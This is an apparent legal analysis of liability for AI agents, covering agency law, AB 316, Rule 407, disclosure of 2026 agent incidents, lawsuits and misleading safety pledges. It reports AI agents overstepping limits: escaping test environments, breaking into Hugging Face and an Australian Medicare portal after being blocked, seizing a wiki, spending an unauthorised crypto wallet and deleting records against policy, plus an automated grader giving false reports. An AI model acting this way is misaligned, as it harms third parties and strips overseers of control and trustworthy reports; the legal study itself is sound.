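It is unclear whether these rules apply to AI. Agency law developed for people and organisations, which can consent to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act calls such software an "electronic agent", but this does not make it an agent under agency law, and the act does not clearly settle what happens when the software exceeds its owner's instructions.

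Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it was an open question whether and when an AI agent's actions legally bind the user who deploys it, according to Reuters reporters Wang and Godoy in *Anthropic affirme que les agents d'IA incontrôlés représentent un risque juridique incertain* (2026).

If a court treats the purchasing agent as a tool, the order is the furniture maker's own, and the company would have to argue that it had made a mistake. Courts are more willing to release a party from a mistaken contract if the other side knew, or had reason to know, about the error. Telling suppliers about the cap would help to prove that, so disclosure helps the company under either approach. The main difference is that under agency law the supplier normally has to prove that the agent had authority, whereas a company that pleads mistake has to prove the mistake.

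An early Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a much simpler system. In 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. It argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, according to press coverage quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California legislators. The tribunal considered it obvious that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

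The decision does not settle the question about agency, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts, and because Moffatt won on the ground that the airline had negligently given him false information, not because the chatbot had authority to change its fares. The case does show that a published limit may give a company little protection. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy on Air Canada's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

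### The deleted records

Telling the supplier about the limits does not protect the furniture maker from a claim over the deleted records. Negligence does not depend on whether the supplier thought the agent had permission, and the written policy would be some of the supplier's best evidence. The company showed that it foresaw the danger when it forbade the agent to change suppliers' records, and it then failed to enforce the rule. Keeping the policy confidential would not have helped, because the supplier could obtain it in discovery.

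As with Wal-Mart's store manual, a jury could treat the breach as evidence of negligence, but not as conclusive evidence. Much would depend on how the company enforced the rule. If it relied on a sentence in the agent's instructions when a few hours of engineering could have confined the agent to order forms, the Hand formula would probably favour the supplier. If it had installed such a control and the agent got around it in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the records of that control would help the defence.

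Having no written limits would be a poor solution, because a jury could still find the company careless and, without a cap, the agent would arguably have had actual authority to order the oak. Monroy, of the consultancy Verdict Insight Partners, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy's advice to document risk controls is a practitioner's judgement rather than a finding about verdicts, but it conflicts with the advice to write less.

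A written prohibition could become almost irrelevant if courts extended employers' liability for their employees to AI agents. An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer took care and had forbidden the act. Under that rule, the furniture maker would be liable if an agent carelessly deleted the records, however well the company had enforced its policy.

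The supplier would also face obstacles. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The supplier might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but the act requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* (2026). The written limit would help the furniture maker against this claim, because it is evidence that nobody at the company meant the agent to touch the records.

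### California's AB 316

In California, the furniture maker cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted by itself, against instructions. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Under the statute, a defendant can still present most other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The furniture maker could show the jury its policy and access controls to argue that it took care, or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. It could also argue that the supplier was careless to let customers' accounts edit stock records.

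Legislators added the wording about evidence after the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The statute probably changes existing law only slightly. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and cited Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. It is less clear whether the statute affects contract claims. Denying that an AI agent had authority to place an order differs somewhat from claiming that the AI caused harm autonomously, although a supplier might try to persuade a court that the two arguments are the same.

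### Ferguson's remarks and the audit trail

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position without a new statute. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson objected to descriptions of AI agents as actors that break loose with "wills and desires of their own". He said companies had sometimes described systems as beyond human control when audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*.

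The remarks don't settle who would be liable. CNA reports Ferguson as suggesting that developers who instruct agents would be liable, while Wang and Godoy include users who do so. In the oak example, the furniture maker gave the instructions and another company built the model. Ferguson's comparison with a tool fits best when the agent followed instructions. An agent that exceeds a written limit has done something its user told it not to do, and Ferguson acknowledged that new questions would arise when a tool behaves unexpectedly.

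FTC Chairman Ferguson's conference remarks indicate what the agency may ask for, though they are not law. Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits they enforced, although Ferguson did not announce such a requirement. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers safety controls on agents. A company without those logs would struggle to rebut an accusation that it had let an agent run without limits.

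### Liability between the developer and its customer

If the furniture maker has to pay the supplier, it may try to recover the money from the model's developer. Anthropic warned investors about claims of this kind in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed publicly on 26 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company said customers might sue even if they had configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves. It added that the liability limits in its terms of use might not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident.

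Wang and Godoy report that Anthropic also described as open whether courts in such a suit will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and whether they will apply strict liability or negligence. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be an inadequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

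The prospectus could become evidence. Anthropic told investors that agents might delete data or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. A customer whose agent did either could quote this warning to show that Anthropic had foreseen the harm. Anthropic could answer that the warning also put customers on notice that they needed to block unauthorised actions in advance, because a person might not be able to intervene in time. That answer would be stronger if Anthropic had warned customers directly and told them how to enforce a spending cap in software, because a furniture maker that uses an agent to buy oak has little reason to read a prospectus.

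## What happens when failures are disclosed

A failure record is stronger evidence that a company knew of a danger than a warning in a prospectus, because it describes something that has already gone wrong rather than something that might. In the second half of 2026, AI companies published accounts of many incidents in which their agents had ignored limits or broken into other organisations' systems. Lawsuits and official investigations followed within months, but this does not prove that the companies would have been safer keeping quiet.

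### How one incident proves notice of the next

A company has notice of a danger if it knows about the danger or has information that would have alerted a reasonable company to it. Suppose that in March a hospital's appointment agent cancels 40 bookings without a clerk's required approval, and the hospital's engineers write a report. In June the agent cancels another 300, including a scan for a patient whose doctors then find her tumour too late. The hospital might have persuaded a jury that nobody could have foreseen the March cancellations, but it would struggle to argue this about June with the March report in evidence.

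The March incident also changes the result of the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a mass cancellation would cost patients $5 million and a software block to prevent one costs $20,000. Before March, a careful engineer might have put the yearly chance of a mass cancellation at one in a thousand. The expected loss was then $5,000, so the hospital could reasonably do without the block. After March, the same engineer might put the chance at one in twenty, which raises the expected loss to $250,000 and makes going without the block negligent.

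The patient's lawyers still have to connect the two incidents. Judges generally admit evidence of an earlier incident only if it was substantially similar to the later one, although they tend to be less strict when lawyers offer it to prove that the hospital had notice of a problem than when they offer it to prove a defect. A precise report can help the hospital. If it shows that engineers traced the March cancellations to a calendar fault and removed it, the hospital can argue that the June incident had a different cause. If the report mentions only "unexpected agent behaviour", the hospital has no specific cause to point to, and the patient's lawyers can compare the earlier incident with almost any later one.

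The hospital must also have had notice before the injury. If its staff discovered the March cancellations only in July, the report cannot prove that they knew in June. The patient would have to argue that they should have known because the cancellations were in the hospital's logs. That argument can establish negligence, but it is much weaker support for punitive damages, which usually depend on actual knowledge.

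### Rule 407 and the investigation report

A company that reports a failure usually also explains how it is fixing it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how an opponent can use that fix in court. If the fix would have made an earlier injury less likely, the opponent cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a fix until after the trial, for fear that jurors would ask why it had not acted sooner. A judge may still admit the fix for another purpose, such as proving that it was feasible if the company denies this.

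The rule protects measures, but many courts hold that finding out what went wrong is not a measure. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the jury to consider a manufacturer's analysis of a fire in a logging machine. It reasoned that an analysis does not become inadmissible just because it often leads to a repair. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a similar view of a report written after a plane crash, in *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989). But in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the same court had upheld the exclusion of a police department's internal investigation because it was part of the department's remedial response. A company writing an investigation report therefore cannot be sure how a judge will treat it, and should probably expect a jury to see it.

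OpenAI (2026) reported both findings and fixes in its 21 July post about the Hugging Face break-in. It said that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and that it had run the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The fixes included stricter controls on its infrastructure and stronger protections for future tests. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the company's investigation and repeated that the models had been "operating under reduced safeguards". If Hugging Face sued for negligence in federal court, the judge could exclude the list of fixes and admit nearly everything else, so jurors would learn why the models had escaped but might hear little about how OpenAI had responded.

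Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the injury that the lawsuit is about. OpenAI's July controls would be protected in a suit over the July break-in. But in a suit over something an agent did in September, the plaintiff could cite those controls to show that OpenAI already knew which precautions it needed. Because the rule concerns admissibility, it does not stop an opponent from obtaining documents about the fix in discovery.

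State courts apply their own versions of the federal rule. California's is similar for negligence claims, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. A plaintiff who sues there over a defective product can therefore use a later design change as evidence against the manufacturer, which the federal rule would forbid.

### The agent incidents of 2026

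Hugging Face had reported the break-in publicly about a week before OpenAI's post, which mainly added that the agents were OpenAI's own. Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the activity internally. Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* reports that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it weeks later. "Weeks" is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the logged actions began on 9 July and OpenAI's post appeared twelve days later. Whether OpenAI noticed during the attack or afterwards would matter in court, because a company that saw the attack happening had a chance to stop it.

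The post also described such incidents as "something we expect to become more commonplace". After that date, OpenAI could hardly argue that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

Other companies searched their own systems in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Google and Meta then reported incidents too, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. These searches were a safety benefit that a lawyer for OpenAI would have had little reason to consider when advising on disclosure.

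Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known but had not disclosed it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. It promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a breach, and on 16 September it published a reporting framework and six cases. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process internal and voluntary, but a step in the right direction.

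By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had taken place in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. The model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader, another model that scores the results, still marked some of its answers correct. In another case, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

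These records are awkward for OpenAI in a way that a human's report would not be, because the model wrote down its doubts in June, in text OpenAI possessed, and nobody at the company acted on them until much later. A plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have monitored that text. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training and evaluation traffic. In a federal suit over the June incident, Rule 407 would bar the plaintiff from using the new monitoring to prove negligence. It would not bar the plaintiff from using it to prove that monitoring was feasible, if OpenAI disputed that.

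The breach of an Australian government portal caused the most diplomatic trouble. For an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. When the Medicare statistics portal denied it information, the agent found a way into the systems behind the public pages and viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that it had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). KBIA dates the breach to 18 July, but most other reports place it in June.

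OpenAI spotted the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The government has since closed the portal and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime.

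The delay matters for safety as well as courtesy, because the government could not repair the weakness OpenAI's agent had found until OpenAI disclosed it. Australia's own agencies had missed the intrusion, and the government is also investigating that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | How outsiders learned of it |
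|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before the press report | Reuters, early September |
| Australian Medicare portal | June, or 18 July | August | OpenAI's email to the government, 10 September |
| Unauthorised use of a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI's disclosure page, October |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Disputed | Hugging Face, mid-July |
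| False reports by an automated grader | 6 October | By mid-October | OpenAI's disclosure page, October |

The dates limit what each record can prove. The Hugging Face break-in could not have given OpenAI notice of what its agents had already done in May and June. It is much better evidence of notice for later events, such as the 20 September escape cited in California's suit. By then OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least two months, and it had told the Australian government about the Medicare portal ten days before the escape.

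### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the company had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The suit followed a shooting at Florida State University and focused on ChatGPT's users, including children. Even at that stage, OpenAI's public statements were the firmest material the state had. The complaint makes its allegations about those statements from personal knowledge and all others "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

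On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. His motion relied on the Hugging Face disclosure, the Medicare breach and statements by OpenAI's leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Chief executive Sam Altman had just told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. That statement is close to a risk threshold, although he made it in a speech and not in a safety framework. The brief described the request as a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

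OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. Even if Florida wins, the state law behind the motion provides for injunctions effective throughout Florida, so an order probably could not control what OpenAI does in California.

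### The complaint of 12 November

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in state court in San Francisco, making a broader demand. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September.

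The nonprofits suing AI companies rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. They allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or property. They can obtain an injunction but not damages. They must also have lost money or property themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

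The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* draws on three kinds of material:

| Material | Examples in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Incidents | The Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare breach, an attempt to hack a university library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia vote counts behind a paywall |
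| Executives' warnings | Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Company documents | Anthropic's amended prospectus, on whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms from future AI |

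The nonprofits rely on press coverage for almost all of this. None of the complaint's first fifteen footnotes refers to an incident report published by OpenAI. The complaint cites the *New York Times*, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters for the four incidents other than Hugging Face, and it cites even the DeepMind paper through an article in *Fortune*. News organisations had learned of some incidents from the companies, so disclosure contributed indirectly. But a plaintiff who relies on press coverage does not need a company to have a disclosure page.

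The warnings matter more here than in an ordinary injury case because plaintiffs seeking an injunction have to show that future harm is likely, rather than prove what happened, as they would in a suit for damages. To show that likelihood, the nonprofits can quote the defendants' own chief executives. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

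Still, a general forecast is weak evidence about a particular model. Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go badly with AI, including what other companies and governments do, while a judge deciding whether to stop a training run would want to know what risk that run creates. Test results and capability thresholds are much more direct evidence of that risk, and the nonprofits will presumably ask for them if the suit reaches discovery. The companies would want to present the fixes they made after each incident, because evidence that a problem is unlikely to recur is a good defence against an injunction.

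The plaintiffs ask the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. Judges seldom issue such broad orders, and this one would affect an entire industry. Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits sued, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

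### The European Commission's inquiries

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported incidents to the Commission before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to reporting serious incidents.

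Despite that early notice, the Commission sent both companies formal requests in October for information about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. By December it was planning to open proceedings against them, possibly that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's official position was that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

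The main legal obstacle is the EU AI Act's exemption for research, which is unrelated to disclosure. The agents escaped during internal tests, so some lawyers argue that the act did not apply. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the act does not cover a model during testing but begins to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this interpretation. If it is right, a company could be liable for assessing the risks of its internal research badly, and its written assessments would be central evidence.

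### Research that Meta did not publish

Litigation over social media offers a comparison, because much of the damaging material there was internal. A young woman sued Meta and YouTube, saying that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyers showed a Los Angeles jury the companies' internal documents. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

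A larger case by US states went to trial in Oakland in August. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. According to *Engagement discontent*, a Business Standard editorial published when the states sued in 2023, some of their evidence came from internal studies that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed in 2021. Meta had not chosen to publish those studies, and its alleged concealment of research became part of the case against it.

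Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial and before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. It agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and paying the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The full sum is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta must also accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about its safety features, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

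Meta denied the allegations, and a settlement is not a finding that they were true. The states also made claims that did not depend on the research, including that Meta collected data about children under 13 without their parents' consent. Nobody can say how much the internal studies added to the $17 billion. The case still weighs against keeping research private, because the secrecy made an allegation of deception possible.

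Two lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm used safety records in other ways. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content, but the company did not intervene. If that is correct, the system created a record that OpenAI had been alerted to the danger. They also compare successive published versions of OpenAI's rules for its models and allege that the company loosened the rules on self-harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide cited reports that Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot by Character's founders because of safety concerns.

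Neither case has shown how persuasive such records are. The *Garcia* claims survived a motion to dismiss, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. According to Mondaq, the court in *Raine* had not decided by early 2026 whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused the death.

### Whether disclosure caused the legal trouble

The Hugging Face break-in would probably have led to litigation even without OpenAI's post. Hugging Face had already detected the attack, announced it and begun reconstructing it from its own logs, and its investigators might well have traced the agents to OpenAI themselves. OpenAI's disclosure identified the culprit sooner and gave later plaintiffs a convenient account to quote.

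The Medicare breach is the best example of disclosure causing trouble. Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so without OpenAI's email there might have been no taskforce and no question of a criminal offence. But much of the government's anger was about how long OpenAI waited, which was a month, and which mailbox it emailed. If OpenAI had promptly called the right department, it could still have been investigated over the breach, but not accused of concealing it for weeks.

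In other cases, partial disclosure created problems. OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki and then had to explain its silence when Reuters found out. California's case relies partly on the alleged gap between the incidents OpenAI published and those it reported to investigators. OpenAI could have avoided that comparison by publishing every incident, but this would have given other plaintiffs dozens more to investigate. It could also have avoided it by publishing none, but it would have risked the simpler accusation that it had hidden everything.

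Executives' warnings can lead to a lawsuit even without an incident. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google under antitrust law, after the companies' leaders had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down for safety. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement between competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The leaders' statements created the legal exposure, but the subscribers are challenging coordination between rivals, not candour about risk or a company's decision to slow down by itself.

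Most of the disputes arose from something an agent or a product had done, but disclosure affected how soon they began, who could bring them and what the plaintiffs could quote. This pattern may understate the legal risk of disclosure because the known cases are not a fair sample. Incidents that companies kept quiet and nobody else noticed have produced no lawsuits, and they cannot be counted.

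## When a public safety statement is treated as a promise

A company can be liable for what it says about safety even if its models never hurt anyone, because US law treats a misleading statement to customers or investors as a wrong in itself. Internal records matter in these cases mainly as evidence that a public statement was untrue.

### Misleading consumers and investors

Four areas of law matter most to AI companies, apart from the bans on false statements in some newer AI statutes. Two of them are consumer law, which protects people who buy a product, and securities law, which protects people who buy shares or bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal securities regulator.

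| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that would affect their choices | No |
| Deception branch of California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property by relying on the statement | The statement was likely to deceive the public | No |
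| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC and investors | The company knowingly or recklessly made a materially misleading statement in connection with buying or selling securities. Investors must also prove that they relied on it and that it caused their loss | Yes |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers of shares sold under a registration statement | The registration statement was materially misleading when it took effect | No, though directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably |

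A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. A misleading statement can be a falsehood or a half-truth, which leaves out something the reader needs to understand the rest.

The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves, so a company can deceive people with sentences that are all literally true. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's later conduct, and each violation of that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. California's prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation without first obtaining an order. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state did not have to prove that the marketing injured any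 particular patient.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the state's consumer laws could apply to statements a company makes outside its advertisements. Nike had defended the treatment of workers in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. The ruling could weaken an AI company's argument that its safety framework is a policy document and not an advertisement.

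Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must include facts in their complaint that strongly suggest the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. They normally get no discovery until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, so they depend on leaks, former employees and published incident reports for those facts. Investors who sue under section 11 don't have to prove anything about the company's state of mind.

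### Three versions of one pledge

Puffery is a statement too vague or promotional for the law to treat as a factual claim. Courts assume that no reasonable buyer relies on it, so a company can usually make such statements without being held liable.

Suppose an AI company tests whether a new model helps novices complete the steps in making a dangerous virus. Its threshold X is a 20% success rate. The novices succeed 26% of the time, and the company releases the model anyway. Nobody ever misuses it. Whether the company has deceived anyone depends on which of three pledges it had published:

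| Pledge | What would make it misleading | Likely result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Almost nothing that a court could measure | The judge dismisses the claim as puffery |
| "We test models before release" | No testing, or testing so slight that the pledge gives a false impression | The company did test, so the claim probably fails |
| "We will not release a model that exceeds threshold X" | Releasing a model above 20% while the pledge still stands | The claim is strong, and the company's own test report proves the breach |

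The second pledge is riskier than it looks. If the company had tested its model only for offensive jokes, the sentence would be true but would probably mislead a reader who took "test" to mean a test for serious dangers.

The third pledge is the most informative about what the company will do, and it creates the most legal exposure. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding deception claims would choose the first. Vagueness protects a company much more directly under the law on misleading statements than in negligence or contract. A company without a written threshold can still lose a negligence case, and it can lose a contract defence because a limit is vague.

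The third pledge concerns the future, which complicates the claim. The law generally treats a promise as a statement of what the speaker intends at the time. If the company meant its pledge in January and changed its mind in June, the pledge was not false when the company made it. The company is exposed if it leaves the pledge on its website after June, when the pledge no longer describes its intentions. It can avoid much of this exposure by withdrawing the pledge before releasing the model, although customers who had already paid in reliance on the pledge might still complain.

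Anthropic changed a pledge of this kind in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had committed it to stop developing and deploying models that crossed certain risk thresholds, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The revised policy no longer required Anthropic to stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had also specified the safety and security measures required at each capability level. Openly revising a pledge disappoints people who valued it, but it is a good defence against the charge of misleading them after the change.

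Vague language doesn't always protect a company. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The complaints allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks, according to a summary by the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child may reasonably take "safe" as a factual claim, even though the word is vague. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI has pointed to its protections for younger users and said that no system is perfect.

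Courts have also taken general assurances more seriously when safety was central to a company's business. After an explosion killed 29 people at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, a federal judge allowed investors to sue over the company's repeated statements about safety.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow, but only if the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The rule applies to codes that businesses sign up to, so it may not cover a framework a company wrote for itself.

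### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about their main risks, usually in a section called "risk factors". They describe most of these risks as events that could or may happen. This wording can become a half-truth once the event has happened, because a reader will assume that it hasn't.

Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that a failure to prevent improper access to user data could harm its business. By then it had known for more than a year that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Investors sued after the full story came out in 2018 and Facebook's share price fell. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claim to proceed because the company had presented improper access as hypothetical when it had already happened. The court did not require the misuse to have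 visibly damaged Facebook's business by the time it published the warning. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without a decision.

In an earlier case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit applied the same principle to a problem Alphabet had already fixed. In March 2018 Google found a software fault that had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users of its social network, Google+, to outside developers. Its legal and policy staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". Alphabet's next two quarterly reports told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that this could be misleading, and treated the memo as supporting the allegation that the silence was deliberate. It dismissed claims over Alphabet's general statements about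 its commitment to privacy, partly because they were puffery. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

Some other courts are less receptive to these claims. The Sixth Circuit, for example, rejected one against the restaurant company Yum! Brands in 2015, reasoning that risk factors exist to warn investors about the future. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, within the Ninth Circuit. If either warns investors that its agents "may" break into outside systems, it should add that they already have, because on this point the law favours more detail about past failures.

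### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that businesses and governments use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which about 18,000 customers had downloaded. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC relied heavily on a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had posted on its website years before it was hacked, which said the company enforced strong passwords and restricted employees' access to sensitive systems. The SEC contrasted these claims with internal records, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer warned that someone who exploited a weakness in remote access could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". Other records described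 weak passwords and employees with far more access than they needed.

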